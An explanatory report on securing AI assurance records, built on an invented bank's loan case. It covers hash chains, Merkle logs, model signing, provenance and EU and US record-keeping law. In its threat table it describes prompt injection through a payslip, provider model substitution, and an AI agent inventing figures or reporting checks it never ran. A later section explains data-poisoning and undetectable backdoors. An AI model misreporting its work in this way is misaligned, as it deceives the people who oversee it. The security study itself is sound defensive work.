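# Securing AI assurance pipelines and checking that recorded explanations are faithful

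## What an AI assurance pipeline records and who might falsify it

An AI assurance pipeline is the chain of records and checks, from training data to audit report, that people use to justify trust in an AI system's decisions. Banks, hospitals and public agencies need one because somebody may later ask why the system refused a loan, flagged a scan or stopped a benefit. The answer comes from files that the organisation usually wrote itself and still holds. Someone may have altered those files or left things out. Even if the files are complete and unaltered, they may contain an explanation that does not match what the model computed.

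In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance, a term from accounting, from auditing. An audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for what went wrong. Assurance includes auditing as a large part, but it also examines the process behind the outcomes, covers the system's whole life and aims to improve the system. Their procedure combines interviews with everyone from managers to affected communities, a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts, with early but encouraging results. An assessor who works this way still depends on the data, models and test results that the organisation supplies, and needs a way to check whether they are genuine.

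### The links, and a loan case

As an example, an invented bank in the European Union decides 100,000 loan applications a year. It has trained a tree-based credit model, which runs each application through several hundred small decision trees made up of questions such as "more than two years in the job?". The model adds up the values at the ends of the branches and converts the sum into a probability of default. The bank lends if the probability is below 8% and refuses if it is above 12%, and a person reviews the applications in between. A language model extracts figures from payslips and bank statements before the credit model runs, and drafts the letter of reasons after the decision. An outside company, the provider, runs the language model, and the bank accesses it through a programming interface.

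File 48,213 is an application for a 12,000-euro loan. The credit model estimates a 14% probability of default, and the bank refuses the application. The bank's refusal letter gives the applicant's existing debts as the reason, since repayments take up 42% of her income. She contests the decision.

The record of that refusal starts well before she applied, with several years of data on past loans and who repaid them. The training record comes next and holds the code, the settings and the list of inputs that the developers allowed. Training produces a stored model, which is a file with a version number. Each application then adds a decision (the inputs, the score, the cut-off in force and the outcome) and an explanation, in her case the letter. A log lists these events in chronological order. Borderline files also get a review, which records the reviewer's name and verdict. Finally, an outside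 auditor examines a sample and writes an audit report.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a small open-source library, covers the middle of this chain by recording six types of event: a source document, a retrieval, a transformation of data, a model's output, a decision and a human sign-off. Each event links to the events it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the evidence. In file 48,213, the refusal traces back to the 14% score, then to the 42% debt share, the figures the language model extracted and finally the payslip. The file has no human sign-off because 14% lies outside the borderline band. A legal article on Mondaq extends the chain at both ends, starting with the board's approval of the use and ending with the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk after an alert.

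Ordinary logs capture human review worse than any other stage of the pipeline. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough when people and AI make decisions together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, careless delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A log entry such as "reviewer 14, refusal confirmed" would look the same whether the reviewer read for twenty minutes or just clicked once.

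### Four questions about one file

Anyone who calls the bank's record trustworthy may mean any of four things:

1. Integrity: is the record unaltered since the bank made it?
2. Completeness: is every event that should be in the record there?
3. Model identity: did the model that the record names produce the output?
4. Fidelity: does the explanation reflect what the model computed?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. If staff discard 300 awkward refusals before they are logged, the log is incomplete even though its remaining 99,700 entries are all unaltered. In model substitution, the provider answers with a smaller, cheaper language model than the contract names, so the log records the answer accurately but attributes it to the wrong model.

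File 48,213 is the harder case. Nobody has altered its entry, and the log contains all 100,000 of the year's applications. An expert re-runs the stored credit model on the recorded inputs and gets 14% again. When he lowers only the debt share, from 42% to 20%, the score drops to just 13.7%, and the bank would still refuse. When he instead changes only the applicant's time at her current address, from four months to three years, the score falls to 7%, and the bank would have lent. The letter does not mention the address. The language model that drafted it had the file and the outcome but no access to the credit model's trees, and it produced the kind of reason that refusal letters usually contain.

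So integrity, completeness and model identity all hold, but fidelity fails. The letter is still plausible enough to convince most readers, probably including the applicant, who might spend a year paying off her debts and be refused again. Changing one input at a time is a crude test because trees combine inputs, but here it shows that lower debt alone would not have got her the loan. Post-hoc explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate each input's influence after the prediction, can also miss what the model did.

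### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every defence of such records. None of them bears on fidelity by itself.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes when the data change. SHA-256, the hash function in AuditWeave, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. The bank can therefore put the hash of a payslip in the log and keep the payslip in its own archive, and a verifier can later check that the archived document is the same one, byte for byte. This check is reliable only if the verifier got the hash from a place that a forger could not reach, because anyone who can rewrite an entry can usually rewrite the hash beside it.

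A digital signature shows that someone used a particular secret key to sign particular data. Suppose a reviewer signs the line "file 51,002: refuse". Her software computes the signature from the line and her secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a colleague later changes "refuse" to "approve", the check fails, and he cannot produce a new signature that passes without her secret key. The signature doesn't show that she read the file, and if she lent her key to the colleague, it doesn't show that she approved the line, because he could have signed it himself.

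With a commitment, the bank publishes a value that binds it to hidden data without revealing the data. Suppose the bank wants to keep its 12% cut-off confidential but prove later that it did not change it. In January it joins the text "cut-off 12%" to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. In June it shows an auditor the text and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. Without the random number, a competitor could hash "cut-off 1%", "cut-off 2%" and so on until one matched. The same method can bind the bank to one file of model weights, but it does not prove that the bank used that model on any given application.

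### Who could falsify each link

How well integrity tools work depends on correctly guessing who might cheat. In the loan case, at least six parties could, and they would leave quite different signs.

| Who | Links within reach | What they might do, and why | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Data, stored model, decision | A fraudster hides instructions in an uploaded payslip so that the language model reports a higher income; an intruder swaps the model file. The motive is money. | The extracted income differs from the payslip; the model file no longer matches its published hash. |
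| Insider | Training, decision, review, log | A developer keeps a forbidden input in the model to improve its accuracy figures; a loan officer raises a friend's income or edits an entry after a complaint. | The stored model uses an input that the training record excludes; an edited entry fails its hash or signature check. |
| Operator | Every link up to the review, and the auditor's sample | The bank omits refusals that suggest discrimination, or rewrites reasons once a claim arrives, to avoid fines and damages. | Often none inside the log. Customers' letters, payment records or a hash held elsewhere may disagree with it. |
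| Provider | The language model's share of the decision and explanation, and its own logs | The company substitutes a smaller model to save computing costs. | Answers to identical test questions change in quality or style. |
| AI agent | Decision, explanation, and the log if it can write there | The language model supplies a missing figure or reports a check that it did not run. Training that rewarded finished files would be cause enough, without any plan to deceive. | The log contains a reported check and no matching access to the document. |
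| Auditor | Audit report | The firm signs without testing, to save time or keep the client. | The report lists no sample, or a second auditor cannot reproduce its figures. |

The operator is the most difficult adversary in the table because it writes the log and owns the disk. AuditWeave links each entry's hash to the one before it, which exposes an altered entry if the later hashes aren't recomputed. But Nakrani acknowledges that whoever controls the storage can recompute them all. Detecting this requires a witness outside the operator's control that holds the log's latest hash and length, which Nakrani leaves to future work.

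AuditWeave also assumes that data is recorded honestly when it is captured. If the bank's software enters a false income, the false figure still gets a valid hash. In such cases, the useful evidence is held by people the bank does not control, such as the applicant in file 48,213, who has the original letter.

### What the law requires of records and explanations

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, imposes its main record-keeping duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, one of which is credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The Act calls the operator the "deployer" and uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A bank that uses a credit model it built itself is both provider and deployer.

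These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, chiefly because technical standards and national authorities were late. For AI in products under existing safety law, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* puts the time from the Commission's proposal to the finished law at about nine months.

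The Omnibus also confirms a large exemption for systems already in use before the new date. The Act applies to their operators only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A credit model that the bank puts into service in November 2027 and then leaves unchanged is therefore exempt. Because this gives a bank some reason to pass off a redesigned model as the old one, a verifier has some reason to want the old model's hash for comparison.

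artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the matching input and the people who verified the result. The article sets no minimum contents for other systems, including credit systems.

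Providers, as the Act defines them, must keep these logs for at least six months (*Article 19*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), and so must deployers (*Article 26*, the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). Both duties cover only logs under the party's control, so the bank may not have to keep records held only on the language-model company's servers. Banks must keep their logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

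These three articles do not require tamper evidence. They mention no hash, signature or outside witness, and they do not require a deployer to show that its log is complete. A table that the bank's own administrators can edit could satisfy the wording of Article 12.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand clear and meaningful explanations of an Annex III system's role in a deployer's decision and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date of application, and the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains the article. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems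 as high-risk apply to Annex III from December 2027. It is unclear from the texts whether an applicant refused in October 2026 can already rely on the right.

Article 86 also does not apply where other Union law provides the same right, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does for credit decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result,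 which is close to what the expert did with the debt share and the address in file 48,213. If the company claims that the material contains trade secrets, it must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests.

AlgoSoc has published an argument that Article 86 will have limited practical effect given this GDPR right. That seems right for file 48,213, where no person took part in the decision, but it is less clear for the borderline files. The GDPR right is firmest where a decision rests solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers a decision that a reviewer makes using the model's score.

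The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of fidelity, but the judgment does not prescribe how a company must check that its account matches the computation, or what evidence of that check it must keep.

American law on refused credit is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of a completed application, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Lenders must keep the application, the information they used and the statement of reasons for 25 months in consumer cases. Like the AI Act, these provisions don't specify how the lender should protect the file against its own staff. The model-risk guidance that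 American bank regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative AI, according to Mondaq's article, so it would cover the bank's trees but not the language model that drafts the letters.

But the official commentary to Regulation B goes further on fidelity than the European texts. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary describes two acceptable ways of picking the reasons, and allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Both suit a traditional scorecard, which awards separate points for income, debts and so on. A model of several hundred trees awards no separate points for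 an address, so someone must first estimate what the address contributed, and the commentary does not specify how good that estimate has to be. The letter in file 48,213 would be unlawful under this rule because it omits length of residence, but neither the applicant nor a regulator could tell that from reading it.

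## Fixing which model, data and settings are under assurance

The expert who re-ran file 48,213 needed the credit model and the code that turns documents into inputs to get 14% again, and he needed the 12% cut-off to call the result a refusal. If the bank has recorded only the hash of the model's trees, it can change the code or the cut-off and the hash will still match.

Suppose the bank had raised the cut-off from 12% to 15% a week before the woman applied. The trees would have given her the same 14%, but a reviewer would have read her file and might have asked about the address.

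A changed system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each document, can have a similar effect. Another applicant earns 2,000 euros a month in basic pay and 500 in overtime, and repays 700. If the prompt tells the language model to count only basic pay, her repayments are 35% of her income and she scores 12.4%, so her application is refused. If somebody adds "include regular overtime", her repayments are 28% of her income. Her score falls to 11.6% and a person reviews the application, even though the hash of the trees is unchanged.

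### What to pin

The bank therefore has to pin everything that can alter a decision or a letter, by recording either its hash or its exact value.

| Item | In the loan case | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of trees; the language model's weights | Retrained trees give the same applicant a different score |
| Code and libraries | The program that runs the trees | An update sends missing values down a different branch |
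| Preprocessing | The rules that turn documents into inputs | Income after tax replaces income before tax |
| Decision thresholds | 8% and 12% | Files move between approval, review and refusal |
| System prompt and templates | Instructions for reading payslips and drafting letters | Overtime counts, or stops counting |
| Retrieval index | The searchable copy of the lending policy that the language model consults for letters | A letter cites a rule that the bank has dropped |
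| Sampling settings and seed | The language model's temperature and random seed | The same file produces a different letter |
| Training inputs | Past loans, training code, settings and seed | Nobody can establish where the trees came from |

The sampling settings matter because a language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list. The temperature sets how often it picks an unlikely word. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers.

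Organisations often fix a model's weights but not the components around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's text, which developers commonly edit after the weights have been signed. Signing the whole bundle, including the templates, and verifying it when the model runs would block the attack.

The bank can do this for everything it holds, but the provider holds the language model's weights. The bank can record the version name it requested and ask the provider to publish a commitment to the weights, which a later proof of the computation could refer to.

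### Signing a model, step by step

Two projects supply most of the tools. Sigstore is an open-source signing service. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. If the bank uses both, signing goes as follows:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest, which lists the files with their hashes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, say that one manifest can cover weights, configuration files and datasets, so the bank can put its thresholds and prompts in the same folder.
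2. The training job proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate for that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so the bank has no long-lived key for a thief to steal.
3. The program signs the manifest. If anyone later changes 12% to 15% in the thresholds file, that file no longer matches its hash in the manifest.
4. The program enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is there, and the bank stores the proof with the model.
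5. Before the model loads, the bank's server hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature, the log proof and the signer's identity.

The last check still works after the certificate has expired, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The log is public so that nobody can sign a model in secret. If an insider signs an altered credit model in the bank's name, the entry appears in Rekor, and colleagues who monitor the log can find it. But they have to trust that Rekor's operator never removes an entry. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a version whose first public log dates from October 2025. It promised outside witnesses to guard against removed entries, but the version did not include them at launch.

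Model signing has spread faster than signature checking. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future*, a July 2026 interview, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that the model-sharing site Kaggle signs models on upload and verifies them itself. Version 1.1 of the signing software, released in October 2025, added support for hardware security keys, and version 1.2 was due soon. But he describes automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX, the frameworks that load most models, as something for the future. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that operators still have to set up verification by hand when they download a model to serve it. One add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many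 machines, checks the signature before the model server starts.

Maruseac mentions that people other than Meta have uploaded models to the sharing site Hugging Face under the name of Meta's Llama. Some were security researchers who wanted to show that a familiar name doesn't prove who made a model. The identity check in step 5 would catch these models if the user requires Meta's signature rather than accepting any valid one.

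In the other case, an intern sabotaged a colleague's training job by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model. The job restarted from the altered copy and produced a less accurate model. Maruseac doesn't name the company or give a date, so outsiders cannot check the story. If it is true, signing the finished model would only have certified the damaged weights. The company needed to hash each checkpoint when saving it, store the hash where the intern couldn't change it, and check the checkpoint against the hash before restarting.

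### Recording where the model came from

A signature identifies who approved the files. Provenance is the record of how those files came about, and two standards dominate it.

The first, in-toto, is a format for signed statements about the steps of a process. A statement about the credit model might read, "this job took the loan data with hash A, the code with hash B and these settings, and produced the model with hash C". NYU's *Software Supply Chain Framework in-toto Graduates from CNCF* (2025) describes in-toto as a record that runs from the first code to installation. In April 2025, in-toto reached the highest maturity level of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees many widely used infrastructure projects.

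SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out how far a reader can trust such a statement. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that SLSA provenance uses the in-toto format and records the builder, the instructions, the parameters and the hashes of dependencies. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero. At level 1 the provenance exists, but anyone can forge it. At level 2 a hosted platform generates and signs it, which makes tampering after the build detectable. Level 3 adds a hardened platform that stops one job from influencing another and keeps the signing key away from the people whose code it runs, isolation that might have stopped the intern. SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November, and it also covers how developers write and review source code.

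The tools prove different things:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature made with Sigstore | A particular identity signed exactly these files | How the signer produced them, and whether they are safe |
| SLSA provenance, level 3 | A hardened platform built the file from the listed inputs | Whether the inputs were sound, and how the file travelled afterwards |
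| in-toto statements | Who vouches for each step, with its inputs and outputs | Steps for which nobody wrote a statement, and the truth of what the signer reported |
| Bill of materials | Which components the file contains | Whether the list is true, unless somebody accountable signs it |

Neither Sigstore nor SLSA records which download site supplied a file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file uploaded to two sites carries the same signature on both.

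Melara and Kuppusamy (2025) report in *Harnessing in-toto Attestations for Security and Compliance with Next-Gen Policies* that auditors still struggle to write rules for interpreting these statements. A long chain of model versions can produce dozens of separate files, and OpenSSF plans to merge them into one in version 2 of the signing format. The first proposal put one statement on each line, but Maruseac notes that somebody could delete a line. Every remaining signature would still verify, even though the file would no longer be complete.

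Provenance also identifies a dataset without describing its contents, so the hash of the loan data doesn't reveal whether they include a forbidden input such as nationality. Trusted hardware can, however, attest some properties of training data, as *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates for language models.

### When the signed file is not the file that runs

Language models are often too large to run cheaply as released, so people quantise them, storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The quantised model is a different file with a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

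A verifier could repeat the quantisation and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained model files, 148 made the source materials available. None recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings.

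Those details matter because a compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can make the quantiser pick another scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantised files from four repositories that did disclose their inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. Once they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each group of weights, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five on ARM processors. So most of these files are reproducible, but their publishers left out information a verifier needs. A single compiler setting gave identical files on all the platforms tested, and the model's prediction error rose by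 only 0.06%.

A signature from whoever quantises the model doesn't tie the file to the original weights, because a dishonest signer can sign a tampered file. Looking for suspicious differences is also weaker than requiring an exact match. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among harmless rounding differences, and their statistical check missed a targeted edit.

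### Why a valid signature does not show that a model is harmless

The measures described so far protect a model only after it has been made. A model that was harmful from the start can still have a valid signature.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data. Suppose a fraudster gets 300 invented loans into the bank's history, each for exactly 11,937 euros and marked as repaid. Some of the trees learn a branch for that amount, and the model then gives a low probability of default to anyone who applies for exactly that amount. The model now has a backdoor, which is a hidden condition, called the trigger, that produces the answer the attacker wants. The hash of the training data is still correct, the provenance is accurate and the signature verifies.

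*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the trigger rule for this kind of backdoor enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, it cannot be as hard to reconstruct as a cryptographic secret. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender learned a rule based on one secret position, but neither did better than chance with a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem. The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the weights and a supply of labelled triggers, so the bank would first have to notice something odd about loans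 of 11,937 euros.

Whoever trains a model can also plant a backdoor in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that outsources a loan classifier to a dishonest company, which then sells applicants tiny changes to their profiles that guarantee approval. Honest training produces a classifier *h*, while the dishonest company produces a classifier *h′* and a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any application *x* into an application *x′* for which *h′* reverses its decision. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can tell *h′* from *h*.

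They prove this in two settings. In the black-box setting, the tester can query the model but not look inside it. The company adds a check to an existing model that reads the least significant digits of an application as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it answers as before. The tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and modified models differ. This works for any model, including the bank's trees, although a loan form with a few short fields may not have room for a signature. An expert who reads the program could notice the added check.

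In the white-box setting, the tester has the weights and the training data and still cannot find the backdoor. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems, such as Continuous Learning With Errors, are hard for every efficient algorithm, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof covers only networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike pre-trained models. Later work extends the result to language models, but with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims formal guarantees for deeper networks. The white-box theorem does not cover the bank's trees, so it gives no reason to think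 inspecting them is futile.

The bank could try to verify the training. Publishing the random numbers used in training afterwards would not expose the white-box backdoor, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honest ones. The bank would have to supply the numbers itself, or get them from several servers, at least one of them honest, and then have the company prove that it used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a proof takes the company considerably more work than the training. A little further training by the bank may not help, because the signature backdoor can be built to survive it. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes are.

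Another approach removes a backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from a program that adds numbers and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, they pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. The chance that any of the three calls is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

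The same idea can work on a credit model. If the true relationship between inputs and outcome is roughly linear, the defender can work out the answer for a suspicious application from the model's answers to random, ordinary-looking ones, because the attacker cannot have corrupted many of those without spoiling the model's accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for relationships close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. The method needs no access to the weights, and the bank can directly test everything it assumes about the model. But it also assumes that whether applicants repay follows, at least roughly, one of these simple patterns, and a bank confident of that would have little need for a model with several hundred trees.

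## Keeping a decision log that shows alterations and omissions

A signed manifest records which model, prompts and cut-offs the bank approved. The decision log records what the bank did with each applicant, and grows by about 400 applications every working day. If the log is an ordinary database table, an administrator can usually change a row without leaving any trace in it.

Engineers worked on detecting changes and gaps in records long before AI. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, traces the design of its log back to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes together to time-stamp documents.

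### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record at position i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ∥ joins two texts end to end. *Mandato* (2026), which logs whether an AI agent had permission for each action, uses this formula.

SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the file number and the score in tenths of a percent, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the hash after file 48,211 is 500.

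| File | Score | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | 6.1% | 500 | 3,500 + 48,212 + 61 = 51,773 | 773 |
| 48,213 | 14.0% | 773 | 5,411 + 48,213 + 140 = 53,764 | 764 |
| 48,214 | 9.3% | 764 | 5,348 + 48,214 + 93 = 53,655 | 655 |

After the applicant complains, a manager changes her score from 14.0% to 16.0% so that the refusal looks less close. A verifier recomputes the hash for file 48,213 and gets 784, but the log contains 764, so the check fails at that entry. If the manager also replaces 764 with 784, that entry passes, but the check fails at file 48,214, whose entry still contains 764 as the previous hash. He can correct that too, which changes the last hash from 655 to 795, but he then has to do the same for every later entry.

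Nakrani found that recording an event in AuditWeave's chain took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to a plain list. A language model takes far longer than that to answer, so the bank would not notice the delay. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also altered chains in 2,000 trials, 500 each of editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one, and the software detected every change.

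That perfect score assumes that nobody recomputes the chain after the change. As Nakrani acknowledges, the score follows from the way a chain works, so the trials mainly show that the code does what its author intended. A manager who edits one entry gets caught unless he also runs the logging software over the rest of the file. He can also cut entries off the end without being caught, because the shorter chain is still valid.

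A method by Schneier and Kelsey gives more protection against intruders. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to make the next one, and destroys the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Thursday finds only the current key and cannot forge Wednesday's entries. But if the bank kept a copy of the first key, it can derive all the others and forge any entry.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

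If the log is a hash chain, the applicant's expert needs all 51,787 later entries, which describe other people, to check file 48,213 against the year's final hash. A Merkle tree would let the bank prove to him that her entry is in the log without showing him anyone else's.

The tree hashes entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until a single hash remains, which is the root. Take the eight files from 48,211 to 48,218, so that the contested file is entry 3. The bank computes the tree as follows:

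1. It hashes each entry, which gives L1 to L8.
2. It hashes each pair: P12 = H(L1 ∥ L2), and in the same way P34, P56 and P78.
3. It hashes each group of four: Q1234 = H(P12 ∥ P34) and Q5678 = H(P56 ∥ P78).
4. It hashes those two together to get the root, H(Q1234 ∥ Q5678).

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the bank gives the expert an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes L4, P12 and Q5678. He hashes the applicant's copy of the entry to get L3 and combines it with L4 to get P34. He then combines P12 with P34 to get Q1234, and Q1234 with Q5678 to get the root. If his root matches the one the bank published, the log contains an entry identical to the applicant's copy.

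Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Sixteen doublings reach only 65,536 entries, so a log of 100,000 needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes with 32-byte SHA-256 hashes. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs only a 3-kilobyte proof. Building the tree also takes little time or memory. The software in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), designed for small networked devices, processed more than 130,000 entries a second and used under 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records.

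A forger can still exploit a carelessly built log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype that logs decisions about AI requests. It hashes entries and the inner nodes of its hash tree differently, so nobody can pass off an inner hash as an entry. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the prototype repeats the last one, so a log of three entries has the same root as a log of four in which the fourth repeats the third. To tell such logs apart, it also checks each proof against a signed count of entries.

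### Giving the latest root to an outside witness

If the bank alone holds the log, it can rewrite a Merkle tree as easily as a chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logger for AI agents, describes an operator who deletes the entries from an embarrassing Tuesday and re-seals the rest, leaving the file internally consistent. In the toy log, the original chain ends in 655 and the manager's version in 795, and both pass every check, so only someone who wrote down 655 beforehand can tell which is the original.

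The bank therefore has to hand over a signed log head, a short statement of the root, the number of entries and the time. It might send one every night to an outside witness, such as a notary or an auditor's server. In Beshane's version, the head also contains the hash of the previous head, and sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Verifiers have to get the bank's public key from outside the log, because a forger could put his own key there beside his signature.

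Each new head should extend the old one, and the witness can check this with a consistency proof, without ever seeing an application. Suppose the witness has the head for the first four entries, whose root is Q1234, and the bank now presents a head for eight. The bank supplies Q5678, and the witness combines its stored Q1234 with Q5678 and checks that the result is the new root. If the bank has since altered or dropped entry 3, it cannot find a value for Q5678 that makes the result match the new root. If the old head covered six entries, the bank supplies Q1234, P56 and P78, and the witness rebuilds both roots from them.

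With a nightly head, the bank can alter that day's entries until the evening, so a shorter interval is safer. The timing can also matter in a dispute. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends keeping funding decisions in an append-only Merkle log and having verifiers check that each record has a trusted timestamp from before anyone contested the decision. In the loan case, a head from the day of the refusal would let a verifier check that the manager had not changed the score after the complaint.

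*Mandato*'s planned version would use a qualified timestamp, which comes from a provider that meets the European Union's eIDAS regulation on electronic trust services. Under eIDAS, data with such a timestamp is presumed unaltered since it was stamped, but the bank could still have sealed a false income.

A dishonest bank could also keep two logs and sign heads for both. It might show the auditor a log with 300 awkward refusals and the regulator one without them, and each would see a consistent history. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website security certificates, has the same weakness. Its designers wanted users to compare the heads they received but, as *NovaFabric* points out, left how to do so to future work. *NovaFabric* instead adopts a scheme by Syta and colleagues in which several witnesses sign each head before anyone accepts it. An honest witness will not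 sign two different heads for the same number of entries, so the bank would need enough dishonest witnesses to get its second log accepted.

The witness also has to be independent of the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites Amazon's CloudTrail, which supplies integrity checks for cloud logs but requires users to trust Amazon. That may be enough when two Amazon customers are in dispute with each other, but not when a customer is in dispute with Amazon. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security that he intends to fund it with a hosted witness service. He therefore has a commercial interest in the argument for witnesses, but the argument is correct, because a witness run by the bank proves nothing to the applicant.

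### Finding decisions that never reached the log

An auditor with the log, its checkpoints and the public keys can verify completeness without trusting the operator, as *Mandato* claims, but only for entries that the operator sealed. If the bank's software discards 300 refusals before logging them, it will still produce valid heads for a log of 99,700 entries, and the witness will sign those heads.

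The bank can give each applicant a signed receipt when she applies. In RuntimeGuard-AI V2, the receipt links the request, the committed record and its sequence number, and shows whether the record has been written to disk. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry and an inclusion proof. If the bank cannot produce them, the signed receipt is evidence against it.

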